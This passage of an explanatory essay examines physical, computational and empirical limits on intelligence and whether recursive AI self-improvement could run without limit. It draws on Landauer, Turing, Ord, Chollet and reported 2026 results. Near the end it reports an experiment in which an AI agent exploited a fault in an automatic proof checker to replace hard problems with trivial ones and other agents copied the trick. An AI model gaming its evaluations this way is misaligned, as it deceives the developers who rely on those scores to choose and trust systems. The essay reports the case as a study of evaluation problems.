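- Intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world. It could still lose a game in which the other side starts far ahead, and it might be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents.
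- Resources. The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and reaching the others would take a very long time.
- Hardware. The best possible silicon chip may be far less efficient than physics allows.
- Algorithms. The best possible neural network may use computing power far less well than some other design would.
- Training data. The available data may lack what a system needs to learn some skills, especially knowledge that people don't put into words.
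- The starting system. Progress may stall early because of flaws in the AI that began it.

A new kind of chip or way of learning could get past the ceilings on hardware, algorithms and data, but no redesign would remove the limits on intelligence itself or on resources. Recursive self-improvement could stop far below the limits of intelligence itself, and two intelligence explosions could end at different levels. Ord notes that discussions of recursive self-improvement sometimes implicitly assume it would stop only at those limits.

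### The energy needed to erase a bit

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy. A computer erases information, for example, when it takes a memory cell that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 and resets it to 0.

1. The entropy of a system that could be in any of *W* equally likely states is *k* ln *W*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin.
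2. The cell had two possible states before the reset and has one afterwards, so its entropy falls by *k* ln 2.
3. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall. The surroundings must therefore gain at least *k* ln 2.
4. Heat *Q* released into surroundings at temperature *T* raises their entropy by *Q*/*T*. So *Q* must be at least *kT* ln 2.

At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, erasing a bit takes at least 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits. Refrigerating the computer doesn't reduce the total energy needed, because pumping the heat out into a warm room takes at least as much energy as the lower temperature saves.

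Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, start from a limit of 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits erased per joule. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least 8 bits, and they assume 10 to account for intermediate steps. This gives at most 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per joule. Chips in 2025 performed about 10<sup>13</sup> operations per joule, which left room for a 3-million-fold improvement, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

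A computer at this limit that ran on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses, could do 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a lifetime of human learning takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which the computer would complete in 28 minutes. One of its operations might accomplish more or less than one of the brain's, but even if the comparison were off by a factor of a thousand, the computer would still be far faster.

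Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. If a circuit outputs whether two bits are both 1 and discards the bits, a "no" could have come from three different inputs. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to recover its inputs. For example, it can keep the first bit and replace the second with a 1 if the two differed and a 0 if they matched. Repeating that step restores the original pair. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could carry out any calculation this way, copy the answer, and then run backwards to return its working memory to its starting state without erasing information. Reversible computers could therefore in principle use less energy per operation than Landauer's limit. They need more memory and run more slowly, though, and they must still erase bits to correct errors. Nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

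### How much room the estimates leave

Energy per operation is only part of the total. Davidson and colleagues measure progress in effective compute, where halving the computation a task needs is equivalent to doubling the hardware.

| Source of growth | Estimated room |
|---|---|
| Better software | about 10<sup>13</sup> times |
| Better chips of the present kind | about 200 times |
| Chips at Landauer's limit | about 10<sup>6</sup> times |
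| More chips, powered by sunlight reaching Earth | about 300,000 times |
| More chips, powered by all the Sun's output | a further billion times |

Software, chips at Landauer's limit and Earth's sunlight together give about 24 orders of magnitude, and using the Sun's whole output raises this to 33. The chip figures come from physics and from Epoch AI's study of chip engineering. The software figure is much less certain. Davidson and colleagues start from a forecast that training GPT-6 would take 100,000 times as much computation as a human uses to learn over a lifetime, which suggests at least five orders of magnitude of possible savings. They then add four to twelve more for data and algorithms better than the brain's, and take the midpoint. They call the whole analysis a rough research note.

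More computation also need not bring a proportionate increase in ability. With 24 orders of magnitude more computation, a chess program that examines every line of play would see only about 16 moves further ahead. A better program wouldn't search every line, so the software estimate matters a great deal and its weakness is a problem.

### Large minds and small neurons

No signal can travel faster than light, which limits how large a fast mind can be if its parts are to stay closely connected. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to cross a human brain, a machine that thinks 10,000 times faster needs its signals to cross in a microsecond to be equally well connected. Light travels 300 metres in that time. A sphere 300 metres wide has the volume of about ten billion human brains, so the limit still allows a very large machine. In a machine as wide as the Earth, a signal would take at least 42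 milliseconds to cross, and a mind running at that speed could do seven minutes of human thinking in the meantime. The machine's parts could still work separately and exchange results, as people do.

Brains reach physical limits much sooner. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* explains that nerve cells make their signals with tiny valves called ion channels, which heat sometimes opens by accident. A thick axon, the fibre that carries a signal away from the cell, has enough channels that a few accidental openings don't disrupt its signals. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that axons become too noisy to use at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already send about six accidental signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than a hundred. Thicker axons are faster, but doubling the width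 doubles the energy used and adds only about 40% to the speed. Wiring also takes up a growing share of the volume as brains get bigger.

Laughlin expects diminishing returns from better brains, not a hard limit. This still gives some support to Kelly's suggestion that people are close to a maximum, if that means the maximum for minds made of neurons, but it tells us little about machines. The same article warned that transistors would become unpredictable at about 10 nanometres, when a single stray boron atom could change how they behave. Chipmakers avoided the problem by redesigning the transistor, but evolution can't redesign the neuron as freely.

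### Problems that no program can solve completely

Some limits would remain even with unlimited energy and time. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input.

Suppose a program H is never wrong about whether another program will stop, though it sometimes gives no answer. A second program, D, takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. D runs forever if H answers "it stops", and stops if H answers "it never stops". If H gives no answer, D keeps waiting. When D is given its own text, either answer from H would be wrong, so H gives none and D waits forever.

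Every reliable program therefore misses at least one case. But the argument also shows that D never stops, and a programmer can add this fact to H to make a program that dominates H, then repeat the process without end. So undecidability proves that there is no best program, at least by this narrow measure, and it sets no upper limit on this ability. However, each improvement of this kind adds only one fact, which has no practical use.

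The limit presumably applies to people too, but it still allows much progress on particular cases. In 2024 an online collaboration determined which five-state Turing machines, a large family of very small programs, eventually stop when started with blank memory. Of those that stop, the slowest takes 47,176,870 steps.

### Proved limits

Most useful problems are decidable, and the practical question is how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. Multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, is the main operation in training and running AI models. The school method takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> multiplications for two *n*-by-*n* matrices. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.81 in 1969, and later work brought it to 2.37. The exponent can't be below 2 because the answer contains *n*<sup>2</sup> numbers, and many researchers expected someone to reach 2.

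Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that in October 2026 an OpenAI model found methods for multiplying matrices with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4, or 2.25. In November a model proved that no exact method can do better. The proof shows that a faster method would let someone merge many networks that check lists for repeated items into one network smaller than is possible.

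For two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, for example, Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* gives 1,073,741,824 multiplications for the school method and 282,475,249 for Strassen's. The new theorem shows that any method needs at least half of *n*<sup>9/4</sup> multiplications or divisions, even with unlimited additions, so no designer, however intelligent, can use fewer than 2,965,821 in this case. But matrix multiplication is only one ingredient of AI, and a better model might need fewer or smaller matrices.

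The other November result concerns two similar formulas. The determinant of a 2-by-2 matrix is *ad* − *bc*, and its permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 13-by-13 matrix, each formula has more than six billion terms when written out in full, but a well-known shortcut computes the determinant in fewer than a thousand multiplications and divisions. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, which computer scientists write as VP ≠ VNP. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes the proof by an internal Anthropic model, and OpenAI released its own proof. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size.

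It is still unknown whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. This question is called P versus NP.

### Assumed limits that fell

Many other supposed limits are only assumptions that computer scientists adopted after failing for a long time to find faster methods. One was that 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of *n* numbers add up to zero, needs about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps, as the textbook method does. Another was that finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of *n* points needs about *n*<sup>3</sup>. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995 in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, using an algorithm that Anthropic's Claude had discovered.

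The old assumptions had looked well supported. Researchers had proved that 3SUM needs about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps if a method can only test sums of three of the numbers at a time. They had also linked 3SUM to many other problems that nobody could solve faster. The new algorithm, which isn't restricted in this way, turns the numbers into a network and counts triangles using an adapted form of matrix multiplication. Because of these links between problems, it also led to faster algorithms for dozens of others. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed.

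Later that month, an OpenAI model disproved a larger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with its size. The model found a method whose number of steps grows more slowly than that, though not slowly enough to settle P versus NP. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* notes that hundreds of papers had relied on the hypothesis to argue that other problems can't be solved quickly.

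Decades of failure by good researchers were therefore weak evidence of a limit. That should also lower confidence in any argument that machines can't do something because nobody has found a way. But the practical gain can be tiny. For a billion numbers, lowering the exponent in the running time from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps, before counting overhead.

### What a worst-case limit leaves open

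These theorems and hypotheses are about the worst case, meaning the hardest input of each size, and usually about exact answers. They may barely limit an agent that rarely meets the hardest inputs or can accept a good approximation.

The travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest round trip through a set of places, is a standard example of a problem that no known method solves quickly in every case. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) describes how Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003. By June, researchers had proved that no tour could be more than 0.01% shorter. Proving that Helsgaun's tour was the shortest took until May 2004 and used the equivalent of 85 years of computing on one processor. The tour found in March would already have been good enough for a delivery company.

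Even the permanent can be approximated reasonably fast if the matrix contains no negative numbers. In 2001 Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found a randomised method that gets as close to the true value as the user wants.

But some problems may be hard in typical cases too. Encryption relies on problems that seem hard in almost every case. If most cases were easy, attackers could read most messages. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) covers meta-complexity, a young field in which a central question is how many of a hard problem's cases are hard. Until someone answers it, we can't tell from worst-case results how much a more intelligent agent would gain on ordinary problems.

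### Outcomes that the data can't predict

Missing information also limits what intelligence can do. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed that a simple model of moving air can be chaotic, so that small errors in the starting measurements grow until the forecast is useless. If errors doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend the forecast by only 20 days. Lorenz argued in 1969 that the real atmosphere is harder to predict, because errors in small features such as individual clouds double much faster. Each improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before, and even near-perfect data could not extend it indefinitely. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day weather at about two weeks.

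AI has made weather forecasts more accurate with less computation, but it has not clearly extended how far ahead weather can be predicted. Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute and beat the leading conventional model on about 90% of the measures tested. In 2024, its GenCast beat the best conventional system for forecasts up to 15 days ahead on 97% of measures.

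Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim challenged the two-week limit on weather forecasts in 2025. They adjusted GraphCast's starting data until its forecasts matched what later happened, and found that small corrections gave useful forecasts for more than 30 days. A forecaster couldn't make these corrections without knowing the later weather. When they put the corrected data into a different AI model, the error fell by at most 21%, so many of the corrections probably made up for GraphCast's own faults. Tobias Selz and George Craig had found in 2023 that another AI weather model fails to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. A model with that flaw would make the weather look more predictable than it is. The two-week limit may be somewhat too low, but these experiments don't refute it.

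Human lives are also hard to predict, even with detailed data. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams received data on 4,242 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables covering each child's life from birth to age nine. The teams also received six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They had to predict the same outcomes for the rest. On a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means that the typical error was only 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average. A simple formula with four variables did nearly as well as the best entries.

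The results don't prove that the answers were missing from the data, because the teams had only about 2,100 families to learn from and worked before modern language models, which add a great deal of outside knowledge. In a follow-up published in 2024, Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why predictions had failed. Some errors came from having too few examples, which a better learner might overcome. Others came from things the survey didn't cover or events after the child turned nine, which more intelligence couldn't recover from the same data.

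The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued in 2016 that limits on prediction place a fundamental limit on intelligent decisions. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) accepts the limits but doubts that people are close to them. In a forecasting tournament about world events, the best amateurs predicted 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted 100 days ahead. Ability can also matter when outcomes are unpredictable. Nobody can foresee the next card in poker, but better players win over many hands. And an agent can often act so that it doesn't need a prediction, as when a farmer installs an irrigation system and depends less on next month's rain.

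### Why experiments take time

When two theories fit all the existing evidence, thinking alone cannot establish which is true. Someone has to make a new observation, and some observations cannot be hurried. A trial of whether a drug keeps patients alive for five years takes five years, though researchers can sometimes use a measure that changes sooner instead of survival.

Intelligence can still reduce the number of experiments. Suppose one of 1,000 theories is true and each experiment takes a month and has a yes-or-no result. Testing the theories one at a time could take 83 years. A researcher who designs each experiment to rule out half of the remaining theories needs only ten months, and running all ten experiments at once, where that is possible, cuts the time to one month. After that, the researcher can't save more time by thinking harder, because distinguishing 1,000 theories takes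 at least ten yes-or-no results and each result takes a month.

A theory can take centuries to test, but past delays overstate how long a more intelligent agent would have to wait. Dwarkesh points out in *Michael Nielsen* that Aristarchus proposed in the third century BC that the Earth goes round the Sun, which implies that the stars should appear to shift during the year. Astronomers did not measure this shift until 1838. Most of that delay came from the lack of good telescopes, which more capable astronomers might have built sooner, and scientists had accepted the theory long before 1838 on other evidence.

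### How distant the limits are

Physics gives good reason to think that an agent with a finite supply of energy and matter cannot become more intelligent without limit. The more serious dispute is whether the limits are close enough to affect the next few decades. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that machines could get near physical limits that brains fall far short of, and that physics permits minds that never sleep and can copy themselves and share experiences. The estimates of Davidson and colleagues support this view of the hardware, even if they are wrong by several orders of magnitude.

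However, the time needed to reach these limits depends on the speed of progress. Improving present-day chips 200-fold takes seven to eight doublings of efficiency, and reaching Landauer's limit takes 21 to 22. If efficiency doubles every two years, these take about 15 and 43 years. If AI research shortened the doubling time to two months, they would take about 15 months and three and a half years. People who expect a very fast intelligence explosion therefore have the most reason to care where the limits are. Davidson and colleagues add that diminishing returns to research could slow progress long before it reaches the limits.

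Some tasks are closer to their limits than others. Proving theorems needs no new measurements, and the 2026 results show how quickly machines can improve at it. Weather forecasts are already useful up to about ten days ahead, and the limit is about fourteen. A machine could therefore be far better than any human mathematician and still be unable to predict whether it will rain on a given day next month.

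## Whether self-improvement could continue without limit

The laws of physics allow AI systems to improve a great deal, but recursive self-improvement may not get that far. Progress speeds up if each gain makes the next one quicker, but if each gain leaves a harder problem behind, progress slows down and could stall long before any physical limit.

### The standard growth equation

Ord starts from an equation that many recent models of self-improvement use:

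d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*r*</sup>

Here *A* is some measure of an AI system's ability, *t* is time and *k* sets the overall speed. When ability doubles, the rate of improvement stays the same if *r* is 0, doubles if *r* is 1 and quadruples if *r* is 2. The table shows how ability grows from a starting level of 1 at an initial rate of 1 per year.

| *r* | Type of growth | After 0.9 years | After 0.99 years | After 5 years |
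|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 1.9 | 2.0 | 6 |
| ½ | Quadratic | 2.1 | 2.2 | 12 |
| 1 | Exponential | 2.5 | 2.7 | 148 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 10 | 100 | none |

When *r* is 2, ability passes every finite level before the first year ends, which mathematicians call a singularity. Any *r* above 1 eventually leads to one. When *r* is below 1, ability grows more slowly than an exponential but never stops growing. The equation predicts growth without limit for every value of *r* because it has no term for a ceiling.

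A hyperbola can fit the data well for a long time and then fail. Thorstad cites a 1960 model of world population that predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Growth can also be faster than exponential without leading to a singularity. If ability *A* improves at a rate of *A* × log *A*, it grows as an exponential of an exponential but is finite at every date. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this formula because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

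### Models of efficiency

Researchers don't agree on how to measure intelligence, so many of these models let *A* stand for efficiency instead, meaning how much research AI systems can do with a given amount of computing power. Ord shows how such a model can produce a singularity, starting from a theory of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>1−*β*</sup>

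*L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is its productivity. The exponent *λ* allows for duplicated work. If *λ* is ½, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. The parameter *β* allows for ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on *A* is below 1, so there is no singularity.

If AI systems do the research, the amount of labour *L* is the computing power *C* multiplied by the efficiency *A*. Replacing *L* with *CA* raises *r*, the exponent on *A*, to 1 + *λ* − *β*, which is above 1 whenever *λ* is larger than *β*. For example, if *λ* is 0.6, efficiency approaches a singularity when *β* is 0.4, because *r* is 1.2, but not when *β* is 0.8, because *r* is then 0.8.

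Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion", because the AI researchers become cheaper to run and more numerous but not more intelligent. He regards it as a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. But he doubts that even unlimited computing power would make current kinds of AI system good at tasks whose answers nobody can check reliably. Efficiency is like the self-amplifying capacity in Chalmers's argument, and we would need separate evidence to link it to other abilities.

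### Improvement in rounds

In practice, improvement comes in rounds, although the equation treats it as continuous. An AI system helps to design a successor, and developers have to train the successor before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, only a finite number can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so ability is always finite, even if every round squares it.

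Ord proves that ability reaches infinity in finite time if two conditions hold, and only then:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains add up to more than any finite amount.

A singularity requires rounds of self-improvement to shorten fast enough that their total length stays finite. If they last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit, so there is no singularity however large the gains are. If they last 1 year, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the total never exceeds 1.65 years, and a system that gained only one point per round would pass every finite score within that time.

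In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple case. Computing speed doubles every two years until AI systems take over the research behind it. Each doubling then makes the researchers twice as fast, so successive doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 0.5 years and so on, which add up to 4 years. The table compares this with a case in which no doubling can take less than a month.

| Rounds completed | Speed compared with the start | Months taken, no minimum | Months taken, one-month minimum |
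|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 24 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 times | 42 | 42 |
| 5 | 32 times | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| 6 | 64 times | 47.25 | 47.5 |
| 8 | 256 times | 47.8 | 49.5 |
| 18 | 262,144 times | 48, less 8 minutes | 59.5 |

If each doubling takes at least a month, computers are 64 times as fast after four years instead of infinitely fast. After that, their speed doubles every month, which is ordinary exponential growth of about 4,000-fold a year.

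Ord thinks a minimum is very likely. Some feedback loops take seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software around itself, but those loops cover only a small part of AI research and would soon run out of improvements. Designing a better training process takes months, and developing a new way to print chips takes decades. If each round multiplies ability by the same factor, he expects an intelligence explosion to go through these phases:

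1. Human researchers produce exponential growth.
2. AI systems take over more of the work and shorten the rounds, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds approach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again but much faster than before.
4. Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The ceiling is hard to locate from early measurements. The usual equation for growth that levels off is d*A*/d*t* = *kA* − *kA*²/*K*, where *A* is ability and *K* is the ceiling. When ability is a thousandth of *K*, the percentage growth rate is only 0.1% lower than it would be with no ceiling. Rising growth rates would not prove that a singularity was coming either, because ability could still be finite at every date. This would be true if ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on.

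### Do ideas get harder faster than researchers improve?

Thorstad doubts that rapid growth would last, partly because good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. Drug companies won more than forty approvals per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in the chip industry fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept to Moore's law, a doubling of the transistors on a chip every two years, only by spending far more on research.

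The chip figures allow a rough test of his argument. An eighteenfold fall over about 21 doublings means each doubling took around 14% more research than the one before. In Solomonoff's example, each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast. The rounds would then last 2 years, 1.14, 0.65 and so on, for a total of about four years and eight months instead of four years. Diminishing returns of this size would delay the singularity in the example but not prevent it. The rounds would stop getting shorter only if each doubling took at least twice as much work as the one before.

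This calculation assumes that all the work is thinking and that difficulty keeps rising at its past rate. Thorstad would object to the second assumption, as he does to Chalmers's defence of the proportionality thesis. Chalmers pointed out that a small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, and that many people more intelligent than Turing couldn't have designed a computer.

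In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, are less worried about ideas getting harder to find. Training more human researchers takes years, but a company could run about twenty times as many digital ones within hours by taking computers off other work. Genewein and colleagues think this may make the problem minor, though the digital researchers would still have to run experiments.

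### Bottlenecks and slow returns

Thorstad also argues that one slow step can delay a whole process. If nine-tenths of the work in a ten-month project becomes instantaneous, the project still takes a month. This is one reason to expect a minimum generation time.

Yudkowsky, writing for MIRI, answered a similar argument from Chollet by saying that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often succeed, which is why the world economy has kept growing. He also imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but can do no new physics or biology experiments, and guesses that progress might be 50 times faster. That would be an enormous change, but by the same arithmetic as in the ten-month project, it implies that about 2% of the work would not speed up at all, so even infinitely fast thought would make progress only about 53 times faster. To go further, the researchers would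 have to shorten the waiting too.

Thorstad also objects that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings and weather forecasts. The chess example depends on the choice of measure, because Elo is a logarithmic scale. He also challenged defenders of the singularity to find a plausible measure that had risen exponentially, and METR's time horizon has since done so. He is still right that past progress took exponentially growing amounts of computing power. If that growth stopped, better software would have to make up the difference.

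### Chollet's claim that science advances linearly

Chollet considers science the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI, because its discoveries provide tools for further discoveries. Yet he claims its progress is "measurably linear". Physics, he writes, advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, and mathematics was not advancing significantly faster in 2017 than in 1920. He thinks growing effort fails to speed science up because researchers need ever more training, specialise more narrowly and struggle to share what they know.

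Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science but blames human institutions and brains. He argues that bureaucracy gets in researchers' way and that every newborn has to learn from scratch, whereas an AI system could copy what another knows. His other objection, that world economic output has grown exponentially, is weaker because output depends on population and investment as well as ideas.

Even if Chollet is right about human science, his claim doesn't settle what self-improving AI would do. Suppose each equal step of progress takes twice as much work as the one before. Science then advances at a steady rate if research capacity doubles with each step, and accelerates if capacity triples. Scientific progress can't multiply human researchers, but progress in AI directly increases the number and speed of digital ones. Chollet's description of mathematics is also out of date, because AI systems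 solved several famous open problems in 2026.

### Machines that can vouch for their successors

Alexander (2019) proves in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* that one kind of self-improvement must end. He imagines machines that only list facts, forever, and scores each machine by the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal it can name. Ordinals extend the counting numbers past infinity. The first ordinal after all the finite numbers is *ω*, followed by *ω* + 1 and, much later, *ω*². A program that prints only names of ordinals is itself a name for the smallest ordinal larger than all the ordinals whose names it prints.

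Suppose machine A knows the code of machine B, and also knows that B lists only truths.

1. From B's code, A can work out a program that prints every ordinal name B will ever list.
2. Since B is truthful, A knows that all of these are real names of ordinals.
3. A therefore knows that the program itself names an ordinal larger than all of them.
4. So A has a higher score than B.

A series of ordinals that keeps getting smaller always ends. For example, the first step down from *ω* lands on a finite number, which leaves only finitely many steps. A series of machines in which each knows the code and the truthfulness of the next must therefore end too. Alexander argues that a designer would normally know both, and takes this as evidence against an intelligence explosion. He allows one exception, in which two machines each write half of their successor and keep their own half secret.

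The theorem limits provable trust rather than performance, since Alexander's score ignores speed and everything a machine does in the world. For example, someone who writes a chess program and then loses every game to it still scores higher than the program. Developers can also build a successor by training and testing it, without being certain that it is truthful. And the theorem sets no maximum length for the series, so a machine that scores *ω* could start one with a million members, or a billion.

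### What the 2026 data show

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, in this case OpenAI's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major mathematical results. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is standard, the models typically gave the correct next piece a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

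Most of the fall in loss is recent. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then dropped steeply. OpenAI also describes a steep acceleration in 2026. Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Even if the acceleration is real, it is weak evidence of self-improvement, because OpenAI attributes most of it to long-term research and computing power, and a smaller part to automation.

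Loss also has a floor, since no model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows where that floor is. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.6, but only a quarter if it is 0.3. The curve must eventually flatten, but that wouldn't show that ability had stopped growing. OpenAI expects smaller reductions near the floor to bring larger gains in intelligence.

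METR's study of Anthropic is more direct evidence. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Outsiders can't check this figure properly because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. The company also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

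Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress accelerated on several metrics around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on WeirdML, where a straight line fitted the results best. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their recent training on such conditions.

A twofold speed-up would fit either the start of Ord's second phase or a one-time gain from AI assistance. To tell which, we would need to know whether rounds keep getting shorter, and Ord suggests that governments could require companies to report their generation times.

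Many researchers took the possibility seriously before these data appeared. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. The sample may not be typical, since 157 others declined or didn't reply.

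### What could slow or stop it

Genewein and colleagues list seven possible bottlenecks on the way from human-level AI to superintelligence:

- Developers may run out of good training data.
- The money, chips and energy that progress requires may grow faster than anyone can supply them.
- Large neural networks may be the wrong kind of system.
- Research may get harder.
- AI systems that learn from human ideas may be unable to form fundamentally new concepts.
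- Nobody may be able to evaluate systems that are better than people.
- Governments or companies may slow development deliberately.

They suggest a way around each obstacle but don't claim to know which would halt progress and which would only slow it. Self-improving AI might help with several, for example by generating training data or using less energy.

To illustrate the problem of new concepts, they imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but on text that includes only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity. This is plausible for a model that only reads, but less clear for one that can also run experiments, which is how people arrived at new concepts in physics.

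Evaluation may be the most serious of these problems for self-improvement, because every round depends on telling better systems from worse ones. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered that a fault in the automatic proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. Developers who used that checker's scores to choose which agents to build on would have favoured the ones that cheated.

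## The argument that intelligence belongs to a society, not an individual

Chollet thinks an AI system can't become far more intelligent by redesigning itself, because most of what makes an agent intelligent lies outside it. If he is right, Good's argument fails at its third assumption, that a designer can raise intelligence by changing the agent alone. This objection is more basic than those about bottlenecks and diminishing returns, which could slow self-improvement even if intelligence belonged entirely to the agent.

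### Chollet's premises

Chollet published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* in November 2017. Some of it concerns the no-free-lunch theorem and the pace of science, but the argument about society stands apart from those and has four steps:

1. A mind works only in combination with a body, an upbringing and a culture.
2. Most human problem-solving ability lies outside brains, in books, tools, computers and institutions.
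3. The environment, and not the brain, is now the bottleneck. People's brains could do more than their circumstances allow.
4. So improving one brain, while everything around it stays the same, can't raise intelligence far.

He compares this to a factory, where speeding up the conveyor belt doesn't by itself increase output. In a later interview, excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he objected to treating intelligence as a property of an isolated brain, the way height is a property of a building. In another excerpt, AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he imagined a device that measures its own acceleration and adds more in proportion. He said air resistance would keep it from reaching infinite speed, and without air something else would. He called this an intuition, not a proof.

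### Bodies and upbringings

To support the first premise, Chollet imagines a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea. He doubts it would survive more than a few days, because the brain comes prepared for grasping hands and eyes on a moving head. He also points to children who grew up in the wild and could not learn language afterwards. He admits such evidence is scarce. Some of these children may also have been disabled before their parents abandoned them.

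Yudkowsky, in his reply for MIRI, accepts that children need other people but denies that this shows where intelligence is stored. The visual cortex also develops badly without light, although genes specialise it for seeing. Brains evolve to depend on whatever is always present. Yudkowsky thinks that if a tenth of our ancestors had spent childhood in total darkness, people would probably have evolved brains that wire themselves for sight without light. Children have always grown up among people, so there was no selection pressure for minds that could develop alone. A designer might still be able to build such a mind, just as engineers use wheels and steel, which no animal evolved.

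This is a good answer to the inference from feral children, though it doesn't show how to build such a mind. Language models avoid the problem in another way. They also depend on human culture, but they learn it from text, and every copy of a trained model has what the original learned.

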